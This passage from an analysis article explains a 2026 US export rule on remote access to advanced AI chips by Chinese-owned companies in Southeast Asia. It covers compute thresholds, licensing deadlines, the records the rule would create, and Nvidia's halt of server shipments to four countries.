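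The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which holds the licence records, apparently did not write the rule. It attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

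The threshold for a large amount of computing power is low. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An NVL72 rack performs 180,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2.88 million. Just over four racks, or 300 Blackwell chips, reach the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta score more than seven times the threshold.

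Companies can't easily avoid the threshold by dividing their chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. To keep 200,000 Blackwells below it, they would need almost 670 sites with no such links. If subsidiaries bought chips on the scale the Reuters source described, the rule should apply to most of them, provided it covers chips a Chinese company owns as well as chips it rents.

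On a plain reading, the licence requirement covers Lanting Malaysia, which has a Chinese parent, whether it owns its ten racks or rents them, because BIS refers to computing power provided "to or for" such a company. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power before 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". For large sites, this partly reverses the permission in the May guidance, though BIS threatens only to cut off future supplies, and doesn't order anyone to switch the machines off.

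### What records the rule will create

From 19 November, BIS should receive an application for almost every legal sale of Blackwell chips to a non-American buyer in Malaysia or the other four countries. For American-owned recipients, sellers have to file reports instead. A server maker selling to Lanting Malaysia today would have to file paperwork. But these records begin half a year after the non-enforcement period ended, so they don't cover purchases made during it.

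The licence applications from existing data centres are more promising, because they concern machines already in place. ABC News reported that data centres serving Chinese companies will also have to identify their end users. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Shipping records lack this information. Companies will keep most of it in their own files, but BIS can ask for it.

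Even with a full set of applications, counting subsidiary purchases would take a lot of sorting. An application could cover racks that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents, or chips that the owner bought before May 2025. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media. TikTok depends on such software, so some of ByteDance's chips may never appear in an application.

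The companies that bought chips through the gap have the least reason to apply. By applying, they would tell BIS that they hold Blackwells, and they would help prove a violation if the seller had no licence. They should also worry less about future export restrictions than an independent cloud firm does, since BIS already normally refuses to license sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. They might still apply if they needed spare parts or if the firm running their data centre insisted.

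Independent cloud firms that apply to serve Chinese customers have some hope of approval, because BIS promises to consider their applications case by case. But Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. A firm that applies may be admitting to something BIS now considers unlawful. If many firms don't apply for that reason, the applications will understate even the rentals.

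BIS could still change the rule, as it is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, only four weeks before the deadline for existing data centres.

### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

Nvidia responded to the rule by stopping deliveries. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which summarises the *Financial Times*, reports that Dell and Super Micro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It does not mention Brazil, the fifth country in the rule. Nvidia declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the stop is temporary. An executive at a cloud company said no one knew how to apply for the new licence while the 90 days were running out.

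The stop makes Nvidia's claim that its partners never used the gap somewhat more believable, because Nvidia evidently has enough power over Dell and Super Micro to hold up their deliveries to whole countries. If it had told server makers in 2025 not to sell to Chinese subsidiaries, most would probably have obeyed. But refusing every order from Malaysia is far easier than recognising a Chinese-owned buyer that presents itself as Singaporean.

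The revenue of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary can't be used to count the chips that went to Southeast Asia, because it includes some of Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan and China. TechSpot also reports that the subsidiary booked $104 billion in 2025, up 72% in a year. At $40,000 a chip, that would be 2.6 million Blackwells, an implausible number for the region.

The disruption has put ByteDance's Malaysian plan in doubt. Two people told the *Financial Times* that some bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani's project had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. If Aolani still needed that money in late November 2026, eight months after the plan became public, it had probably not yet paid for all 500 racks. So some or all of the 36,000 chips in the best-known Blackwell deal in Southeast Asia may never have reached Malaysia.
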